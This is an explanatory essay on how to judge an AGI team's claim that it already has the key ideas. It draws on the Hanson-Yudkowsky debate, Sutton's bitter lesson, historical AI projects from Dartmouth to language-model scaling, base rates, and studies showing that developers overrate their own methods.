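# Judging whether an AGI project has the key ideas it needs, and how far to trust developers' own assessments

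## What does it mean for a project to have the key ideas?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that can learn and do roughly the full range of intellectual tasks that people can. Building one was the original goal of artificial intelligence research, but several ambitious early projects failed, and most of the field moved to narrower problems during the 1970s and 1980s. Interest returned in the mid-2000s, when a small group of researchers took up the name AGI for the old goal, and again with the large language models behind products such as ChatGPT. Wang (2007) tells this history in *Artificial General Intelligence*, an introduction to the field that he last updated in February 2026, and warns that people use the name to mean different things. Some mean a machine that can solve every problem people can solve. Others mean one that can solve every computable problem, or one that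 can at least attempt any problem that can be represented to it.

AGI teams often say that they already have the key ideas and that the rest is engineering, scale or time. "Key ideas" here means the design principles without which a system would not reach general intelligence, even with unlimited computing power, data or engineering. A system's architecture is its parts, what each part does, and how the parts exchange information and learn. A team can have an architecture without having the key ideas. For example, it can draw a box labeled "concept formation" and connect it to every other part without knowing how a machine would form a concept.

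In *Essentials of general intelligence*, Voss (2002) made a fairly typical developer's claim. He wrote that general intelligence comprises a limited number of distinct but highly integrated components, that existing hardware and software were already adequate given the right design, and that "the trick is correctly choosing a few critical development options". His team had a working prototype meant to have roughly the abilities of an animal, and had left language, abstract thought and formal logic for later. He withheld some of the algorithms as proprietary. None of this is unreasonable for a developer to write, but an outsider has to work out how much Voss was claiming and which parts the prototype could support.

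### Four claims that sound alike

"We have a promising idea" is a modest claim. A team can support it by showing that, on some task that matters, the idea does something a simpler method does not. One careful comparison can be enough. Many such claims are true, but we can infer almost nothing from them about how far away AGI is.

To claim "We have most of the architecture," a team has to know roughly what the complete set of parts would be, though it is doubtful that anyone can list them in advance. It then has to show that its own parts run and work together. Wang divides an AGI project into a theory in ordinary language, a model in symbols or mathematics, and a program that implements the model. A team may have nearly all of its theory but only a tenth of its program, and "most of the architecture" could refer to either. Some developers also hypothesize "cognitive synergy", meaning that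 an incomplete set of components does little, which makes a weak partial system even harder to interpret.

A team that says "only engineering or scale remains" is claiming that no undiscovered idea is needed to get from the present system to AGI. Nobody can observe that directly. The nearest substitute is a record of steady improvement as the team adds computing power, data or ordinary engineering, over a range wide enough to make extrapolation reasonable. The improvement has to show up in the abilities the system still lacks. If the system keeps getting better at what it already did well, but the same failures remain after each addition, the record is evidence against the claim.

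To support a claim that it has built AGI, a team needs a definition it fixed beforehand and broad success on tasks the system has not met before. Wang regards such claims as personal opinions, because researchers have not agreed on a measure. That seems slightly too strong, since even people who reject a team's definition can check whether the system meets it. More usefully, he also warns that people often say a system has a capability when they have shown only a single instance of it.

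People easily reuse evidence for a weaker claim to support a stronger one. If Voss's prototype worked, it could support the claim that he had a promising idea about animal-like learning. His statement that current technology is adequate is a version of the stronger claim that "only engineering remains", and his evidence for that was mainly his theoretical model.

### A few insights, or thousands of details

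Any claim stronger than having a promising idea assumes that general intelligence rests on few enough ideas for one team to find them all. If it rests on ten thousand, a team with a dozen good ones still lacks nearly all of what it needs.

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued about how far AI depends on a few large insights in a series of blog posts in late 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the posts and a live debate from 2011. Their main subject was whether one AI could improve itself so quickly that it outgrew the rest of the world ("foom"). The number of ideas mattered because a small project could only pull that far ahead if a few ideas accounted for most of an AI's power. Yudkowsky asked how much of the AI problem "compresses to large insights"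 and how much is "unavoidable nitty-gritty".

In 2011, Yudkowsky guessed that "there's probably about ten more insights" to find, each about the size of Judea Pearl's work on causality. He was sure the number was not one or a thousand, and thought it was probably not a hundred, but he admitted that the estimate was intuitive. He based it partly on comparing what cognitive science already explained with what it did not, and partly on the biology of the brain. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes, most of it junk in his view, and its roughly thirty thousand genes have to specify the whole body. Chimpanzees have almost the same brain areas as people, and he argued that the five million years since the two lines split were too short for evolution to build complex new machinery. Yet chimpanzees do no science, so he concluded that slight changes to a fairly compact design had made an enormous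 difference.

The genome argument is a weaker guide to a project's prospects than it seems, because it limits only the length of the recipe, and a short recipe can still be very hard to find. Yudkowsky himself, replying to Hanson in the comments on *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2008), distinguished whether compact insights exist from whether anyone is likely to find them in reasonable time.

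Hanson imagined a venture capitalist reading the business plan of "UberTool", a company that expects to improve its own tools so fast that it will dominate most industries. He asked what could persuade the investor that the plan had even a tiny chance. He compared UberTool with the work of Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computer tools could help to improve one another. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed a working system with a mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. By the early 1970s he had lost most of his funding, and the team dispersed. Hanson doubted that the trouble was a few missing insights. He thought that even seeing modern tools through a time machine would not have helped Engelbart much, because tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users.

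Hanson applied this to minds by separating architecture, the most important and least modular features of a system, from content, its many small modular ones. A new city in the desert with a better street plan would not empty New York, because a city is good mostly for the number of people there doing particular things. Hanson thought a mind was similarly powerful because it knows a great deal and has many routines. In AI research he saw "innumerable permutations on a few recycled architectural concepts". He calculated that twenty deep insights, each doubling a system's effectiveness, would multiply it by about a million (2 to the power of 20), which he called nowhere near enough.

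That sum concerns one project overtaking the world, which is much harder than building AGI. Hanson granted that architectural insights exist, and that something important changed between chimpanzees and humans, probably the ability to accumulate culture. He asked how many more such steps there were. Someone could accept his whole case against a sudden takeover and still think a particular laboratory had the ideas it needed for AGI.

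Later events have not settled the matter. In *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, an interview by AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, Hanson still held that intelligence consists mainly of many tools, none of them fully general. Deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, fits poorly with that view because one general method has picked up many different skills. A commenter on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later attempt to score the debate, recalled Hanson's model as implying that deep learning could not work at all, though Hanson might reject that reading. Deep learning also fits poorly with Yudkowsky's earlier view. He has since written that it scaled and generalized faster than that view implied.

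### Scale in place of design

Deep learning fits better with a view that neither man had made central to the debate. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argued that over seventy years of AI research, general methods that exploit growing computing power had beaten methods that build in human knowledge. He gave examples from several fields. In chess, a program using massive search defeated the world champion in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand the game. Twenty years later, search combined with learning from self-play succeeded in Go. In speech recognition, statistical models beat systems that contained knowledge of words and the vocal tract, and neural networks then relied even less on built-in knowledge. Computer vision researchers replaced hand-designed features with networks that learn their own.

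Sutton argues that built-in knowledge helps at first and pleases the researcher, but later stops helping and hinders progress. He also concludes that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex", so developers should build in only methods that let a machine discover those contents. He and Hanson both think that a mind needs a vast amount of content, but Sutton would let the machine learn it, while Hanson had more sympathy for people such as Douglas Lenat, whose Cyc project entered common-sense knowledge by hand.

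Sutton chose his cases himself, and they come from fields where success was fairly easy to measure. The winning methods were also ideas that somebody had to think of, such as self-play and convolution, in which a vision network applies the same small filter all over an image. The essay gives good reason to distrust hand-built detail, but it doesn't show that a team with a large enough computer needs no further ideas, or that the methods that scaled in chess and speech will scale to everything else.

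The three views imply different tests for a team that claims to have the key ideas. On Yudkowsky's view, a small team could have them, but its members should understand why their system will work. In *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence* he complained that rival schools of AI never asked each other to go through the cognitive operations step by step and show how intelligence would result. Voss gave part of such an account in his paper, but readers cannot check the steps he kept secret. Hanson would grant the team its architecture but ask where the content will come from and who else is improving the system. A follower of Sutton would ask what happens when the system gets ten times the computing power, and would count a long list of hand-designed modules as a bad sign. Voss does better on that last point than one might expect, because he wanted his system to acquire its knowledge instead of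 loading it from a database. But he also thought the hardware of 2002 was enough, which is hard to reconcile with any view that progress depends mostly on scale.

### The vocabulary of testing

Suppose a team says that its new memory module lets a program learn to solve puzzles (the numbers that follow are invented). A *held-out test* uses tasks that the developers could not see or train on. In this case, outsiders write a hundred new puzzles after the team has frozen the program, and it solves 60. A *baseline* is a simpler or standard method to compare with the new one. If an ordinary program of the same size solves 58, the module can account for little of the score. An *ablation* removes or replaces one component to see how much the result depends on it. If the team takes the module out, retrains the program and still scores 59, nearly all of the result came from the rest of the system.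 The *harness* is the software around a model during a test, which determines what the model sees, remembers and can use. If the harness lets the program keep notes from one puzzle to the next, the program may solve 75 with no change to the program itself.

A *base rate* is the share of comparable past cases in which a claim proved true. If one in twenty similar claims proved true, the base rate is 5 per cent, or odds of 1 to 19. The figure depends heavily on which cases count as comparable. Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about this. Hanson compared advanced AI with farming and industry, while Yudkowsky thought it too new for such comparisons to settle much.

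A *likelihood ratio* is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Yudkowsky's example is a machine known to reason correctly, which reports an 80 per cent probability that a fair coin came up heads. A listener can infer that the machine has seen evidence favouring heads by 4 to 1. Multiplying the prior odds by the ratio gives the updated odds, so evidence of that strength would move the 1-to-19 claim to 4 to 19, or from 5 per cent to about 17. A polished demonstration that 90 per cent of sound projects and 60 per cent of mistaken ones could stage has a ratio of only 1.5, and would raise the probability from 5 per cent to about 7.

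### What mistakes cost

Funders can lose their money by believing a false claim or miss a very large return by doubting a true one. Hanson noted that a large enough return could justify investing in UberTool even if its chance of success were tiny. But every claimant offers the same return, so its size doesn't help funders choose among them.

Rival researchers who misjudge a project's claim to have the key ideas mostly lose time. They can lose a decade by following a false claim, or by dismissing a true one and continuing with their own approach. Sutton points out that time spent on one approach is time not spent on the other, and that people become psychologically committed to theirs. Forecasters who make either mistake produce less accurate forecasts, which mislead the people who plan around them.

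For governments, doubting a true claim can be far worse than believing a false one. Believing a false claim may lead to needless rules, a wasted emergency programme, and people taking the next warning less seriously. Doubting a true one may mean having no safeguards when the system arrives. If acting on a false claim does harm C and ignoring a true one does harm L, then acting is worthwhile once the probability of the claim exceeds C / (C + L). If L is 99 times C, that threshold is 1 per cent. Hanson reasoned similarly in 2011. He thought Yudkowsky's scenario improbable but was still glad that people were working on it.

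## How have earlier claims to have the key ideas turned out?

The oldest claim of this kind is in the document that gave artificial intelligence its name, *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*. In it, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) asked for money for a summer workshop and conjectured that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They wanted to make machines use language, form concepts, solve problems that only people could then solve, and improve themselves. They thought ten carefully chosen people could make "a significant advance" on at least one of these in two months.

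In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (2014), Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh concluded that predictions as plausible as those in the 1955 Dartmouth proposal have rarely turned out so wrong. The organisers were as expert as anyone could be at the time. They had divided the problem into parts, and they knew that trying every possible answer would be too slow. Armstrong and colleagues think the organisers' vocabulary misled them. The organisers understood words such as "concept" informally and could capture some of that understanding in a formal model, so they assumed they could capture all of it.

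That verdict is a little harsh, because the proposal admits that nobody had yet formulated its idea about language precisely or worked out an example. For the most part it claims only to have a promising idea. It overreaches on hardware, calling the inability to write good programs the major obstacle and playing down the lack of machine capacity. The IBM 701, a leading computer of the time, held 73,728 bits, or about nine kilobytes. Anyone who compared that with a brain could have questioned whether it was enough, since nearly all of the brain's processing would then have to be wasted. Armstrong and colleagues also wrote in 2014 that none of the tasks was complete. Language models, running on machines with many millions of times the memory, have since made that hard to maintain for language, and the proposal's conjecture has held up much better than its plan for the summer.

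### The General Problem Solver

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had a working program sooner than most. In August 1956 their Logic Theorist, written with Cliff Shaw, produced the first mechanical proof of a theorem, which came from Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*. But all the program's methods and knowledge were specific to logic, as Laird and Rosenbloom point out in their review of Newell's career, *In Pursuit of Mind* (1992).

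Simon made a much larger claim in a banquet speech in November 1957, which he and Newell published as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958). Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints long passages. They said they had "the elements of a theory" of heuristic problem solving, which uses rules of thumb where no efficient procedure exists, and that any large, fast computer could now show intuition, insight and learning. They predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, would discover and prove an important theorem, and would write music that critics valued. They also predicted that most psychological theories would take the form of computer programs or qualitative statements about the programs' characteristics. Their evidence included a program that could tell an O from an A, one that played checkers fairly well,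 and several that could handle the rudiments of chess. Simon warned that there were still very few successful examples.

A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, forty years after Simon's prediction. In a 1998 email to the computer scientist William Rapaport, *citation needed for your prediction about chess*, Simon called his predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again for the same reasons. This is a good reason to score a claim by what its author wrote at the time.

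The General Problem Solver, or GPS, was the program meant to extend the theory beyond logic. Its first flowchart was a month old at the time of the speech. GPS compared the current state with the goal, found the most important difference, and chose an action that would reduce it. If it could not take that action yet, it treated the obstacle as a new problem and applied the same method. Laird and Rosenbloom give the example of someone in Pittsburgh who wants to reach an office in California. The main difference is a distance of two thousand miles, so the method selects a flight. The traveller is not at the airport and has no ticket, so reaching the airport and buying a ticket become the next problems.

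GPS solved a variety of puzzles this way, and later planning programs copied the method. But a programmer first had to formulate each problem by listing the possible actions and the relevant facts (location, tickets and money, but not the colour of the traveller's coat). Laird and Rosenbloom describe knowing what to include as a key insight in solving any problem. Much of the intelligence in a GPS solution therefore came from the programmer, as anyone who watched one prepare a new puzzle could have seen.

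Newell and Simon had one of the key ideas but were wrong about how many others they needed. Ohlsson (2012) judges in *The Problems with Problem Solving* that their search for general problem-solving strategies failed, but that their theory of heuristic search still explains much of how people tackle unfamiliar problems. By the early 1970s, they were urging researchers to ask where problem formulations and strategies come from. Newell then spent the rest of his life working on what had stopped the early programs from becoming a general theory of mind, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *Allen Newell* (1997).

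Some people doubted the chess prediction immediately. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* quotes one contemporary who saw the papers on the chess program and laughed because he "knew too much about chess". He recalled this long afterwards, so we should discount it somewhat. Still, the program never played remarkably well, and a strong player could have found that out in an afternoon.

### Dreyfus and the problem with constant doubters

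Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher with no background in AI, made the best-known criticism in *Alchemy and AI*, a 1965 paper for the RAND Corporation. He described a cycle in which early success led to lofty claims, followed by unexpected difficulty and disappointment, and he expected the optimism of 1965 to end in disappointment too. He argued that computers could not handle the ambiguity of ordinary language, that people recognise objects partly through unconscious processes, and that decent chess programs were a long way off.

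Armstrong and colleagues find Dreyfus's predictions astonishingly good for 1965, and often right for the right reasons. They also think readers at the time had little reason to believe an outsider who contradicted the experts so rudely. But Dreyfus went too far when he suggested that computers might be near their limit and that nobody could work directly towards building intelligent machines. He didn't foresee that researchers would find new methods for the problems he had identified.

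A commenter on *AI prediction case study 2* (2013), an earlier version of the Dreyfus study, objected that we can learn nothing from a man who always says no. If 75 per cent of a dataset belongs to class A, a program that always answers "A" will be right 75 per cent of the time, and a useful predictor has to do better than that. Armstrong replied that Dreyfus had also given specific examples and correct explanations, which are weak signs of good judgement.

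I think both points hold. Someone who rejects every claim is right whenever a claim fails, so his record is evidence of how often such claims fail, not of his insight. His reasons are more useful, because in them he names particular abilities that a rival could test.

Armstrong and colleagues find a similar warning in John Searle's 1980 "Chinese room" paper. AI programs of that period labelled their symbols with words such as "red" and "block". One of them, SHRDLU, could respond sensibly to a request to pick up a big red block, but it could not connect those words to anything outside its small artificial world. Readers who replaced the labels with arbitrary codes would have judged the program's understanding more accurately.

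### Cyc and the Fifth Generation

Douglas Lenat began Cyc in 1984 because he thought the missing ingredient was common-sense knowledge, which his team entered as logical statements. He expected that once Cyc knew enough, it would read texts and learn the rest with much less help, and he hoped to reach that point in about a decade. A mid-1980s estimate was that the job would take 250,000 rules and 350 person-years. By 2017 Cyc held about 24.5 million rules and assertions and had taken more than 1,000 person-years.

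Cyc could draw conclusions that a database could not, and its company won government and commercial contracts, including work on searching medical records. But Cyc never learned enough by reading to replace most of the hand entry. An outsider could have tracked its progress without understanding the logic, by asking each year how much new knowledge Cyc had acquired without a person entering it and whether the estimate of the total needed had grown again. It is hard to say whether Cyc counts as an AGI project, though. Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2016), in *A Review of 40 Years in Cognitive Architecture Research*, note that Cyc is presented without claims about general intelligence, although another survey lists it as an AGI architecture.

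Japan's Fifth Generation project also bet on logic, but with new hardware. The government launched it in 1982 as a ten-year programme to build highly parallel computers that would run logic programs, and its planners hoped for machines that could converse, translate and reason with large stores of knowledge. The engineers built the parallel machines and a programming language for them. But ordinary commercial computers improved so quickly that few customers wanted special ones, and the project did not produce machines that could converse. The project measured its hardware in logical inferences per second, which was a reasonable measure of speed. But nobody had shown that a machine could understand a sentence by making enough fast inferences, and a sceptic could have pointed this out in 1982.

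### OpenCog among hundreds of designs

Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term AGI, believed that intelligence needs many methods working on a shared store of knowledge. In a 2006 talk, he argued that ten years might be enough to reach a "positive singularity", if people really tried. He launched OpenCog, an open-source version of his design, in 2008. He and his colleagues later described the full architecture, CogPrime, as a plausible route to human-level intelligence and beyond. OpenCog controlled virtual animals and parts of some robots, and researchers used its components to analyse genetic data.

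The first OpenCog did not meet its goal of becoming generally intelligent in ten years. Goertzel could answer that he never got the funding and effort he had asked for. This is a weakness of conditional claims, because whoever makes one can nearly always find a condition that somebody failed to meet. Around 2020 the team began to rebuild the system as OpenCog Hyperon, with a new programming language and a more scalable knowledge store, and it released an early version in 2024. If the old software was merely slow and awkward, the rebuild was engineering, as the claim would predict, but if the team also had to replace the learning methods, it had been missing ideas. An outsider in 2015 could have asked to see the main components improving one another on a single task. Hyperon is unfinished and should count as undecided.

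OpenCog was one of many cognitive architectures, which are designs for the overall structure of a mind. Kotseruba and Tsotsos report an estimate of about three hundred, and they mapped 195 from surveys and catalogues. They kept 84 that had a running implementation, at least one practical application and several peer-reviewed papers. Of these, 49 were still active. Only a few explicitly aimed at AGI, and the survey names seven: Soar (Newell's last system), ACT-R, LIDA, SiMA, Sigma, CogPrime and Wang's NARS.

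The survey found more than 900 projects built with the 84 architectures. More than a third of these projects simulated psychological experiments, but different architectures seldom simulated the same one. The only task that several of them shared was the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between rods, and even then the teams compared their programs with different human data. Each program typically showed only some of the abilities claimed for its architecture, and readers often could not tell whether an ability came from the architecture or from code written for that particular program. Kotseruba and Tsotsos also left out deep learning, because its methods mainly solved practical problems and did not form a unified framework. That definition was defensible in 2016, but it excluded the approach that later produced the most general systems.

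### Two minorities that were right

Neural network research also had a history of overclaiming. In 1958 the *New York Times* reported that the US Navy expected the perceptron, Frank Rosenblatt's early learning machine, to eventually walk, talk and be conscious. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a mathematical account of what simple perceptrons could not do, and interest declined. It revived in the 1980s, then faded again. By the early 2000s Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and a fairly small group around them were still arguing that networks with many layers would learn better features than people could design.

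The researchers who backed neural networks had some evidence for them. LeCun's networks had been reading handwritten digits since 1989 and bank cheques since the 1990s, and in 2006 Hinton and two colleagues found a way to train deeper networks one layer at a time. But other methods did about as well on digits, and nobody had shown that the approach would work on large, messy problems, so a careful outsider in 2006 could reasonably have doubted it. By early 2012 doubt was harder to defend. Several speech-recognition groups had found that deep networks beat their own older systems, and in a public competition in 2011 a Swiss team's network had recognised traffic signs more accurately than the average person. In the 2012 ImageNet contest, a network by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton had to name the objects in a large set of photographs whose labels the organisers had withheld. Its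 five best guesses missed the right answer for 15.3 per cent of the photographs, compared with 26.2 per cent for the runner-up.

The people who bet on scaling language models had a shorter wait and better evidence. In 2017 Joel Hestness and colleagues at Baidu reported that error fell along a predictable curve as they added training data in language modelling, translation, and speech and image recognition. In early 2019 OpenAI released results for GPT-2 at four sizes, and the larger versions did better on tasks nobody had specifically trained them for. In January 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI fitted a formula to many such models. When neither data nor training limits the model, its loss (its average error in predicting the next word or word fragment) is roughly proportional to N^(−0.076), where N is the number of adjustable parameters. Doubling the model therefore cuts the loss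 by about 5 per cent, a small gain that had continued over a very wide range of sizes.

Many researchers thought the curve would flatten, or that better prediction of text would bring little else. GPT-3, which OpenAI described in May 2020, had more than a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2. Its loss stayed close to the trend, and it could do new tasks after seeing a few examples in its prompt. The formula had given good grounds to expect the lower loss, but much weaker grounds to expect the new abilities. The scalers were therefore partly lucky or had good intuition, and it is hard for outsiders to tell which.

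In both cases the insiders could show, on tests that other people could repeat, that their method kept improving as they added data and computing power. Newell and Simon had no such record in 1957, and Cyc's growth was mostly in the amount that people had typed in. The claims that proved right were also narrower than the ones that failed. The neural-network researchers were right that learned features would beat hand-made ones, and the scalers were right that larger models would keep getting better. Neither result shows that either group had every idea needed for AGI.

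### What the timeline data can say

Case studies let the author choose the cases, so a larger dataset would help. The closest one available covers predictions of when AI will arrive. Two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found 257 AI predictions made between 1950 and 2012, of which 95 gave a timeline for human-level AI. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How we're predicting AI*, found that experts contradicted one another considerably and that their predictions looked just like those of non-experts. Excluding dates after 2100, the standard deviation was 26 years for experts and 27 for non-experts. More than a third of the predictions put AI 15 to 25 years after the time of writing, and those that had already failed showed the same pattern.

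None of this measures whether anyone had the key ideas. A neural-network researcher in 1990 might have had the right approach but been wrong by decades about when it would succeed, and someone with no approach could guess a date correctly.

Armstrong and colleagues distinguish goals that need only "grind", meaning hard work and resources, from goals that need new insights. People can often predict grind fairly well, at least when they are not running the project, but insight is much harder to predict. If experts had known that only grind remained, their predicted dates should have drawn closer together as the work advanced. Up to 2012 there was no sign of this. Either ideas were still missing or the experts could not agree on whether they were, and in both cases an expert's confidence that "the rest is engineering" deserved little weight by itself. The data can't show whether one unusual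 team knew better than the rest.

The same case studies also compare Ray Kurzweil's view of his own forecasting record with other people's. Kurzweil, an inventor, published many predictions for 2009 in a 1999 book. Nine volunteers judged 172 statements from it, and 42 per cent of their assessments were "true" or "weakly true", which Armstrong and colleagues consider impressive for such specific forecasts. In his own reviews, Kurzweil gave himself 102 out of 108 (94 per cent) and 127 out of 147 (86 per cent). The lists differ, so the scores are not exactly comparable, but the choice of list is unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

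### How many claims have proved true?

The success rate of earlier claims depends mostly on which projects are counted. A commenter on *AI prediction case study 1*, the earlier version of the Dartmouth study, argued that the Dartmouth proposal resembled an industrial project plan. He would compare it with other ambitious scientific projects, including the Fifth Generation, which failed, and the Manhattan Project, which succeeded. Comparing it only with plans for thinking machines gives a much lower success rate.

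No project in these histories has succeeded by the strictest definition, which is building an AGI that nearly everyone accepts as one. But a short run of failures is weak evidence. If each of the seven AGI architectures in the survey had an independent 35 per cent chance of success, all seven would still fail about one time in twenty. With 84 architectures, the same would be true if each had a 3.5 per cent chance. Many of the projects are also still running, so it is too early to call them failures.

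A looser definition counts an approach as successful if it became central to the most capable general systems. Neural networks and scaling meet this definition, and the success rate depends on which other approaches are counted alongside them.

| Cases counted | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| The seven histories above (Dartmouth, GPS, Cyc, Fifth Generation, OpenCog, neural networks, scaling) | 2 of 7 | 29% |
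| The seven AGI architectures named by Kotseruba and Tsotsos, plus the two successes | 2 of 9 | 22% |
| The 84 architectures in their final list, plus the two successes | 2 of 86 | 2.3% |
| All of the roughly 300 architectures, plus the two successes | 2 of 302 | 0.7% |

Someone who thinks heuristic search was also vindicated could make the top row 3 of 7, or 43 per cent. All these figures have problems. The two successes are in the table because they succeeded. They are also whole movements that included many failed projects, while each failure is a single project. If all of neural-network research counts as one case, then all of symbolic AI probably should too, which would leave very few cases to count.

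The top rows overstate the true success rate because they miss forgotten failures. A team that ran out of money before publishing leaves little record, and even the survey's final list included only architectures with a running program and several papers. The bottom rows understate the rate, because most of those architectures were models of human psychology or tools for particular jobs, and their makers never claimed to be close to AGI.

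If a team says it has most of the architecture, or that only engineering remains, a reasonable starting probability that it is right is about 1 to 10 per cent. The low end comes from the broad counts. The high end is roughly half of the 22 per cent in the second row, because the two successes were chosen with hindsight and the claims that proved right were narrower than this team's. The halving is a judgement, and someone else might set the high end at 5 or 15 per cent. To reach even odds, a claim that starts at 10 per cent needs evidence that favours it by 9 to 1, and one that starts at 1 per cent needs 99 to 1.

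## Why do developers overrate their own approach?

A team that claims to have the key ideas usually offers its own confidence as evidence, often with a table in which its method beats the others. The more often developers report such wins when their method is no better, the less this evidence should raise a starting probability of 1 to 10 per cent. Nobody can measure how often this happens in AGI projects, because none has finished, but researchers have measured it for much smaller inventions, where other people later repeated the comparison.

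### The same methods, judged twice

*On the optimistic performance evaluation of newly introduced bioinformatic methods* (Buchka, Hapfelmeier and colleagues, 2021) examined methods for cleaning up the raw data from one laboratory chip, which measures chemical marks at about 450,000 places in human DNA. Researchers had proposed dozens of these methods, and a paper introducing a new one often compared it with older ones.

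Suppose one team introduces method B and reports that it beats method A. Later, a second team introduces method C and compares it with both. The second team wants C to win but has no particular reason to care whether A or B does better, so its paper contains a neutral comparison of A and B, meaning one by people who developed neither. Buchka and colleagues looked for pairs of methods that were compared both in the paper introducing the newer one and in at least one later neutral paper. Because they followed the same pairs, they could separate the developers' advantage from any general tendency of newer methods to be better.

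They found 19 such pairs in 27 studies. The newer method won 18 of the 19 comparisons (94.7 per cent) in its own developers' papers, but only 64.3 per cent of 77 neutral comparisons, counting a tie as half a win. The newer methods were probably still better on average, since they won more than half of the neutral comparisons.

Many of the papers contained several sub-studies, each testing a different aspect of the methods. When Buchka and colleagues counted these separately, which gave them 28 pairs, the newer method won 83.2 per cent of 164 comparisons by its own developers and 61.2 per cent of 667 neutral ones. Developers reported some tests that their method lost, so a reader can learn more from the individual results than from the overall verdict alone.

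A rough calculation shows that a developer's reported win is weak evidence that a new method is better. Suppose 64.3 per cent of new methods really are better, and all of these win in their own papers. For 94.7 per cent of all new methods to win in their own papers, about 85 per cent of those that are no better must win too. The likelihood ratio is then 1 to 0.85, or about 1.2, so a reported win would raise a claim's probability from 10 per cent to between 11 and 12 per cent. This is only a guide to the size of the effect, because the neutral win rate isn't quite the same as the share of methods that are truly better.

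Buchka and colleagues meant their study as an illustration, and it has several weaknesses. They did not search the literature systematically. The person who extracted the results knew which papers were neutral and expected to find a bias. They counted a narrow win the same as an easy one. The comparisons also overlapped too much for them to calculate confidence intervals. Nineteen pairs is not many, although the developers' rate would still have been 84 per cent if two of their wins had been losses.

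The gap also doesn't show that individual developers exaggerated. If journals reject new methods that fail to beat the old ones, the published papers will report many wins, some of them due to luck, even if every developer reports honestly.

In *The self‐assessment trap*, Norel, Rice and Stolovitzky (2011) described this pressure in computational systems biology, where referees or journals require researchers to compare their own methods with others. They surveyed 57 papers in which researchers had assessed their own methods. None of the papers presented a method as good but not the best. Most of the papers that reported the best performance used only one or two performance measures. When researchers used more than two, most methods did not come first on every measure.

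In *The self-assessment trap* (Simply Statistics, 2011), a statistician describes a genome conference where several speakers presented programs for matching short pieces of DNA to a longer sequence. Each speaker's table ranked their own program first and Bowtie, written by a colleague of the statistician, second. He concluded that Bowtie was probably the best. To compare AGI projects, an outsider can likewise ask each team which rival it ranks second.

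### From biology to AI

The biology figures don't transfer directly to AGI. Two teams can compare a pair of biology programs fairly quickly by running both on the same data. An AGI developer often chooses the definition, the tasks and the milestones as well as the method, which leaves more room for favourable choices. But thousands of people try a well-known AI model soon after its release, so a company that inflates its results risks embarrassment. AGI developers probably overrate their own methods too, though possibly by a quite different amount.

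Machine-learning researchers do at least show a similar bias about their own papers. In *How do Authors' Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors' Perceptions*, Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues (2022) asked people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS 2021, a leading conference in the field, to estimate the probability of acceptance before the reviews came back. The question included the acceptance rate over the previous four years, which was about 21 per cent. The median answer was 70 per cent, but the conference accepted only 25.8 per cent of papers. The respondents' papers were not unusually good, since 27 per cent of the responses concerned papers that were accepted.

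Rastogi and colleagues scored each forecast by squaring the difference between the probability and the outcome, with acceptance as 1 and rejection as 0, so lower scores are better. The authors averaged about 0.4. An author who always said 25 per cent would have scored about 0.19, and one who always said 50 per cent would have scored 0.25.

Authors' forecasts of up to about 35 per cent matched the real acceptance rates quite well. Above that level, papers whose authors were more confident were accepted no more often than the others. An outsider could therefore have learned something from an author's low forecast, but very little from differences among the higher ones.

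### How a fair-minded developer gets a flattering result

Developers have to choose what data to test on and how to measure success. Buchka and colleagues point out that people tend to test a method on the kind of data they know, which is often the kind they had in mind when they designed it. This need not be dishonest. A team that thinks intelligence is mostly logical reasoning will naturally choose reasoning problems, and its system may do well on them while failing at everything the team considers secondary.

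Developers also spend more time debugging their own program than a rival's. If their own produces a terrible result, they look for a mistake, but if a rival's does, they may just put the result in the table. They know which settings suit their own method, and may run the rival's program with its default settings. A reader can ask how many hours the team spent getting the rival's program to work, though few papers give the figure.

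Selective reporting can make a method look better than its rival when it isn't. Suppose a developer tries four variants of a method, each no better than the rival and with an even chance of beating it on a given dataset. If the chances are independent, at least one variant will win about 94 per cent of the time. The developer then reports that variant and describes the others as early versions. Real variants resemble one another, so the true figure would be lower. But developers also choose among datasets, measures and settings, and each choice gives them another chance to win.

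Attachment makes these choices harder to notice. Sutton's remark that researchers become psychologically committed to their approach seems right, although such commitment is difficult to measure. The closest evidence is about research conduct. In *Bounded research ethicality*, Lindkvist, Koppel and Tinghög (2024) asked 11,050 researchers in Sweden how well they followed good research practice compared with others in their field. About 44 per cent rated themselves above their peers, and less than 1 per cent below. Respondents also compared their field with others, and 29 per cent rated their own field higher while 8 per cent rated it lower.

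This is only indirect evidence, because someone can be smug about research ethics and still judge an algorithm accurately. But the survey's description of good practice included reporting methods and results openly and judging other people's work fairly. Lindkvist and colleagues suggest that people who think they already do better than others will pay less attention to guidance against bad practice, because they assume it is meant for somebody else. They could easily treat advice about fair baselines the same way.

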